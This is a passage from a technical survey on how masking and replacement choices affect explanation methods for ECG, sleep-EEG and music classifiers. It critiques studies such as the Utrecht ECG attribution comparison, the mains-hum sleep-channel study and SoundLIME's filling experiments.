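The results on artificial data suggest that this leak doesn't usually ruin the explanations. If the generator alone preserved the prediction, we wouldn't expect the masks to match the planted features as well as they do. The objection is stronger for an individual signal whose important features aren't known, because we can't tell whether the kept readings or the generator preserved the prediction. FIT and the formula of Meng and colleagues avoid the leak because their generators aren't given the readings they replace, though they can still infer them from the rest of the signal.

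### Realistic to whom?

The measures in the realism table compare signals with each other, but a classifier may be sensitive to differences that barely affect these measures. Suppose heartbeats from one hospital contain a faint hum from the power supply, with a height of 0.01 on a scale where the R peak is 1. If that hospital treats sicker patients, the network may have learned to use the hum as a sign of disease. A generator that produces smooth beats removes the hum from the part it fills in. Over 30 readings, this changes the squared distance by only 0.0015, much less than moving the R peak by one reading would, but it may change the prediction.

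The 2026 paper partly addresses this for its counterfactual signals. It warns that a generator can change a prediction by adding small, meaningless patterns that exploit weaknesses in the classifier, and its method penalises changes outside the mask to prevent this. With random noise added to half of the time steps as a check, more than 80% of the counterfactuals for FreqShapes and LowVar still had the intended class, so those predictions probably did not depend on fragile patterns.

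The test doesn't cover the attribution version, or a classifier that responds strongly to something the generator leaves out. A more direct check would compare the network's internal activations for generated signals with those for unseen real signals. It could also regenerate parts of the signal that are known not to matter, such as the background in an artificial dataset, and measure how much the output changes.

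## Studies of heart, brain and sound recordings

In recordings of hearts, brains and music, a blank stretch often means something. A flat line in an ECG may come from a loose electrode, and a quiet muscle channel may mean that the sleeper is dreaming. Even a realistic replacement for a masked segment can therefore bias a network towards one answer.

### Twelve attribution methods on heartbeats

*Signal or noise?*, a study from Utrecht published in March 2026, used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. Software had reduced each ten-second recording to a median beat, a composite of its beats with much of the noise removed. For each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, the researchers trained ten convolutional networks from different random starts on eight leads of this beat. The mean area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They explained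 the 90 networks with 12 attribution methods, which produced more than 1.5 million maps.

Most of the experiments left the ECGs unaltered. Maps from different families of methods had little in common. When the researchers applied the same method to networks that differed only in their random initialisation, the maps had an average correlation of 0.52, ranging from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. They also replaced one network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Most methods then produced maps unrelated to the originals, but the maps from SmoothGrad, plain gradients and guided backpropagation still bore some resemblance to them even when no learned weights remained. These maps must partly reflect the shape of the ECG or the design of the network.

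For the perturbation test, the researchers replaced the 1% of points with the highest absolute scores, then the next 1%, and so on for 30 steps. They adapted the replacement from ROAD, using a straight line between neighbouring points plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. (One figure caption describes the noise as multiplied instead of added.) After they had replaced 30% of the input, the areas under the ROC curve were approximately:

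| Attribution method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input, plain gradient | 0.65 |
| Most of the others | 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

The researchers conclude that GradCAM's maps have only a weak connection to what the networks rely on.

### Noise in every filter or in a third of them

The gap of 0.42 between SmoothGrad and GradCAM may be largely due to where the replaced points lie. GradCAM takes its scores from an internal layer, where the network has already combined the leads and reduced the number of time steps. It therefore marks broad stretches of the beat in all eight leads at once, while gradient-based methods can mark single points in single leads.

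Each filter in the first layer covers seven readings in eight leads, or 56 values. If we replace 30% of the values at random, the chance that a filter position contains no replaced value is 0.7⁵⁶, or about 1 in 500 million. Suppose instead that the beat has 600 readings and we replace one block of 180 in all leads. The block touches only 186 of the 594 filter positions, so 69% of them receive the original signal. Real maps lie between these extremes, but a GradCAM mask clearly leaves much more of the beat free of noise.

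The noise itself also favours gradient-based methods. For small noise, the output changes by roughly the noise at each point times the gradient there, so

variance of the change ≈ 0.25² × sum over replaced points of (gradient)²

Ranking points by the size of their gradient makes this sum as large as possible, so the plain gradient would do well in the test even if the interpolation removed no information. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so it is good at showing where a noisy ECG is sensitive to further noise. This could be one reason it came first, although its maps are also usually less grainy than the plain gradient's.

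The Utrecht researchers added the noise to stop the model from learning a simple linear relationship, but their networks aren't trained during the test. The noise mainly makes the input less like the smooth median beats in the training data. If the unit is millivolts, the noise's standard deviation of 0.25 is about as large as the tallest normal P waves.

The study reports no random masks, so we can't tell how much of the 0.42 is an artefact. If replacing random single points also brought the area down to 0.75, most of the methods would be no better than chance, and GradCAM's 0.92 would need a comparison with random blocks of the same length. A more direct check would be to add the same noise to the original values without interpolating. This removes much less information, so a similar fall would suggest that the noise caused it. When Šimić and colleagues replaced whole segments, GradCAM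 did almost as well as feature ablation, which is another reason not to dismiss it.

Even a smooth interpolation can make a heartbeat look diseased. The P wave is missing in atrial fibrillation, so replacing the P wave of a healthy beat with a nearly flat line makes the beat look more like atrial fibrillation, but the same replacement changes almost nothing in a patient who already has the condition. Similarly, replacing the QRS complex with a line produces a beat with very low QRS voltage, which is another of the nine diagnoses.

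Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, avoid flat lines by altering single heartbeats around a typical beat of the same or opposite class. They line up the beats in time before averaging them so that small differences in the timing of the R peak don't blur the average. They prefer to centre the alterations on typical beats rather than the original beat because this makes the differences between explanation methods clearer. As with the weighting scheme of Šimić and colleagues, a clearer difference doesn't show that the better-scoring method is more faithful.

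### Mains noise in place of a sleep channel

In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) studied which of three simultaneously recorded channels a network needs to recognise sleep stages: the EEG, the electrooculogram (EOG, which records eye movements) or the electromyogram (EMG, which records muscle activity). The usual test sets one channel to zero, but they object that a channel of exact zeros is highly irregular in such recordings. Electrodes commonly pick up a 50 or 60 Hz hum from lights and power lines, and a faulty electrode may return only this hum. A classifier should have learned to ignore the hum, so it should be a more neutral replacement than zeros.

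They trained a convolutional network to sort 42,218 half-minute samples from 22 people with insomnia into waking, REM sleep (when most vivid dreams occur) and three stages of non-REM sleep. Its F1 scores ranged from 40% for the lightest non-REM stage to 73% for the middle one. To imitate the hum, they replaced a channel with a 50 Hz sine wave of amplitude 0.1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They had standardised every channel, so the replacement was much weaker than a normal signal. Over ten rounds of cross-validation, they counted how many samples moved in or out of each combination of true and predicted stage, and compared the results with those from replacing the channel with zeros.

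Both replacements gave broadly the same ranking. The EEG mattered most for every stage except the lightest non-REM stage, where the EOG came first. But several effects differed significantly between the two, and the hum seemed to make them larger. For waking samples that the network had mistaken for REM sleep, the relative importance of the EEG and the EOG depended on the replacement.

Ellis and colleagues take the larger effects as a sign that field-specific replacements are useful. But both replacements remove the same information, the whole channel, so any difference between the results must come from how the network responds to the replacement itself. The larger effects could just as well mean that the hum is less neutral than zeros.

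There is also a problem with the sine wave. The recordings have 100 readings per second, exactly twice the frequency of the hum. If the wave starts at phase θ, reading n is

0.1 × sin(2π × 50 × n/100 + θ) = 0.1 × (−1)ⁿ × sin θ

The readings alternate between two values unless θ = 0, in which case they are all zero and the replacement is only the Gaussian noise. The experiment may therefore have compared zeros with faint random noise and hardly tested mains hum.

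The network may also not have learned to treat a channel of pure hum as missing. Its training data contained hum mixed with real signals, and the researchers had removed the samples marked as containing recording errors. A quiet channel can also be informative. Muscles relax almost completely in REM sleep, so the network may treat faint noise in place of the EMG as evidence for that stage.

The strongest support for the ranking comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't alter the recording and also generally ranked the EEG first. In the lightest non-REM stage, two of its three versions ranked the EOG first, as did both replacements. The order of all three channels was less certain. For correctly classified REM sleep, only one version gave the same order as the replacements.

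Training a network without a channel avoids the need to choose a replacement for it. *Multichannel Polysomnographic Sensor Fusion for Automatic Sleep Stage Classification* takes this approach. Removing two EEG channels lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 85.6%, and balanced accuracy, which gives every stage the same weight, from 78.5% to 63.3%. As in the retraining study of emotion recognition, the original network may depend on the removed channels much more than the six-point fall in accuracy suggests.

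### Removing a frequency band

Specialists often describe brain activity by its frequency, so a map of which moments mattered to a model may not help them much. In *Novel Approach Explains Spatio-Spectral Interactions in Raw Electroencephalogram Deep Learning Classifiers*, Ellis, Sattiraju and colleagues (2023) removed one frequency band from one EEG channel at a time. They converted the channel to frequencies with a Fourier transform, set the band's components to zero and converted the result back to a signal. Their network used 19 channels to distinguish 30 people with major depression from 28 healthy people. Its balanced accuracy averaged 76%, but they explained the network on a test group where it made no mistakes.

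They measured how the removal changed each channel's share of the relevance, because the outputs of EEG networks often hardly change. For people with depression, the slowest band, below 4 Hz, mattered most at the front of the head, which fits earlier research. They also interpreted changes in the other channels' shares as interactions. This is risky because the shares always add up to one, so if the altered channel loses relevance, the others must gain some, even in a network that treats every channel separately.

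Removing a frequency band also creates an artefact, though not a flat patch. A sharp cut in frequency spreads brief events out in time, just as a sharp cut in time spreads energy over many frequencies. *The demodulated band transform* (2015) calls this "time leakage" and describes it as smearing and ringing around sudden events. For example, removing everything between 8 and 12 Hz from an EEG that contains a single brief spike adds a ripple at about 10 Hz on both sides of the spike, so the network receives a small oscillation before the spike occurs. The ripple's height falls only in inverse proportion to the distance from the spike, so one second away it can still be 8% of its height at the centre.

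A mismatch between the two ends of the recording causes further ringing. *DropoutTS* warns that filtering out some of the frequencies this mismatch creates can cause severe oscillations at both ends. A 25-second window cut from a longer EEG, as in the depression study, need not begin and end at the same voltage.

In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) use a recording of a man saying "one" to demonstrate the problem. They kept only the frequencies from 124 to 130 Hz, which contain a strong harmonic of his voice. Setting the other Fourier components to zero produced visible oscillations, especially in the first 2,800 readings, or about a third of a second, but an ordinary digital filter with gradual edges did not. Their method therefore uses such filters to split a signal into bands, then searches for a small set of bands that preserves the network's prediction.

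They compared it with methods that include *FreqRISE* (2024), which sets random groups of Fourier components to zero. The test kept the top 10% of frequencies and measured the average probability of the true class, so a higher value is better:

| Ranking | Spoken digits | Sleep stages | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.207 | 0.289 | 0.811 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.604 | 0.714 | 0.715 |
| FreqRISE | 0.858 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
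| FLEXtime | 0.907 | 0.746 | 0.868 |

The test appears to select individual Fourier components and set the rest to zero, which would cause the ringing that FLEXtime avoids. The ECG column is also hard to interpret, since a random tenth of the frequencies gave a higher value than those chosen by Integrated Gradients. With only two classes, the network may tend to predict one of them when most of the signal is gone.

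On artificial signals with known important frequencies, FreqRISE and FLEXtime did not differ significantly, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 and 0.90. Zeroing components therefore doesn't always spoil an explanation. However, these signals were sums of steady waves, with no sudden events for the ringing to spread, whereas an ECG has a sharp spike in every beat.

Other methods try to remove a frequency band without creating artefacts. *timeXplain* (2020) uses a filter with very steep edges, which separates neighbouring bands well but tends to ring for longer. It can also replace a band with the same band from a randomly chosen real recording. This resembles shuffling, and the new band may not fit the rest of the signal. In *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) train their masks with an added term meant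 to reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

Even a perfect filter can remove more than intended. The depression study used recordings from Malaysia, where the mains frequency is 50 Hz, and one of its bands ran from 25 to 55 Hz. Removing this band also removed any mains hum left in the recordings. A network that used the hum as a sign of disease, as in the earlier hospital example, would seem to rely on fast brain activity.

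### Filling gaps in a spectrogram

Many audio networks receive a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency is at each moment. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, tested how the values used to fill masked regions affect explanations of a network that detects singing. The network takes a spectrogram of about 1.6 seconds of music and estimates the probability that someone is singing at the central moment.

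Mishra and colleagues used SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio that divides the spectrogram into ten segments, either in time or in frequency. The three segments with the largest weights in its linear model form the explanation. They compared five ways of filling the masked segments: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the average of the excerpt, and Gaussian noise.

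For one excerpt, to which the network gave a 91.5% probability of containing singing, the top three segments were 1, 4 and 3 when masked segments were filled with zeros, 5, 7 and 8 with the excerpt's average, and 1, 8 and 2 with noise. In six of the eight excerpts examined in detail, no segment was common to the explanations from all five fillings. The explanations also depended on the filling in 1,800 further excerpts from two music collections. Explanations with the average were the most similar to those with zeros, while explanations with noise often shared no segment with those with zeros.

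These differences are partly due to chance, because SoundLIME draws its masks at random and repeated runs can disagree even with the same filling. Mishra and colleagues used 70,000 random masks per explanation to reduce this, and they excluded the lowest value in the dataset as a filling from the larger comparison because its results remained unstable. Ten segments allow only 1,024 (2¹⁰) different masks, so trying each one once would have been faster and removed the randomness completely.

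To find the best filling, they built excerpts with known answers. They took 50 songs with separate recordings of the voice and the instruments, and replaced three of the ten time segments in an instrumental excerpt with the voice alone. They made 2,000 such excerpts and kept the 656 in which the network correctly detected singing. A good explanation should consist of the three segments with the voice. The chance of picking all three at random is 1 in 120.

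| Filling | All three right | At least two right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Gaussian noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| Random choice of segments | 0.8% | 18% |

The lowest value did worst, even though it is the closest of these to silence. One likely reason is that sudden silence is unusual in this music, since the instruments usually continue when a singer pauses. Because the spectrograms use a normalised logarithmic scale, zero is close to an average level rather than silence, which probably explains why it gave results similar to the excerpt's own average. Mishra and colleagues point out that zeros can make quiet regions louder.

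Mishra and colleagues chose the filling by comparing explanations with known answers, which is better than choosing it by the size of the change it causes. They acknowledge that the test excerpts were themselves out of distribution, because the network had learned from singing mixed with instruments, not voices alone. Another weakness is that the known answers treat all three voice segments as equally important, but the network only has to detect singing at the central moment. It detected singing in 33% of the excerpts, close to the 30% chance that three segments picked at random from ten include any particular one. We would expect this if the network mostly needed the voice in one central segment, although other explanations are possible. In that case, an explanation could be faithful and still count as wrong because it ranked the other two voice segments low.

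### A missing sensor or a missing event

A mask can imitate either a missing sensor or a missing event. Mains noise imitates a sensor that fails to record ongoing brain or muscle activity, so it suits tests of which channels a network needs. Instrumental music without the voice imitates what a working microphone would record if the voice were absent, so it suits tests of which part of a recording led to the network's prediction.

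Masking part of an ECG beat can seldom be justified as simulating a loose electrode, which produces a flat or noisy trace for as long as the contact is poor, often in several leads. For example, leads I and II both use the right-arm electrode, so both fail when it is loose. The Utrecht study used median beats, where a flat ST segment would require the electrode to fail at the same point in most of the beats. A better replacement for an abnormal ST segment would be a normal one that fits the rest of the beat. This would simulate a missing event, and finding a suitable segment requires medical knowledge or a good generator.

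*audioLIME* (2020) separates a recording into sources, such as voice and instruments, then leaves out one source at a time. Sounds add up instead of hiding one another, so blanking a rectangle in a spectrogram can remove parts of both a voice and a guitar. A listener can judge whether the recording sounds natural with a source left out. But separation is imperfect, and a faint trace of the voice might be enough for a network to detect singing.

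Masking a signal with a plausible absence still doesn't show whether an explanation is right. The Utrecht study had no record of which points its networks used, so we can't tell from it whether SmoothGrad found those points or only the ones where noise disrupts the networks most. The sleep study has the same limitation, although its ranking, like the bundle branch block map, agrees with medical knowledge.

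Researchers in these fields have begun to test explanation methods on data where the right answer is known. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* compares methods on simulated data. It also found that studies rarely explain such networks. A search in November 2021 returned 5,951 publications on deep learning with EEG, and only 33 of those examined used an explanation method. For sound, *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) tests explanations with adversarial examples, where the researcher knows exactly what was added to the recording.

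The sleep study could obtain a partial ground truth from real recordings by training a network with the muscle channel always taken from a different, randomly chosen sample. The channel would then contain no information about the sleep stage, so its correct importance would be close to zero. Any consistent change in the predictions after replacing it with zeros or hum would be an artefact.
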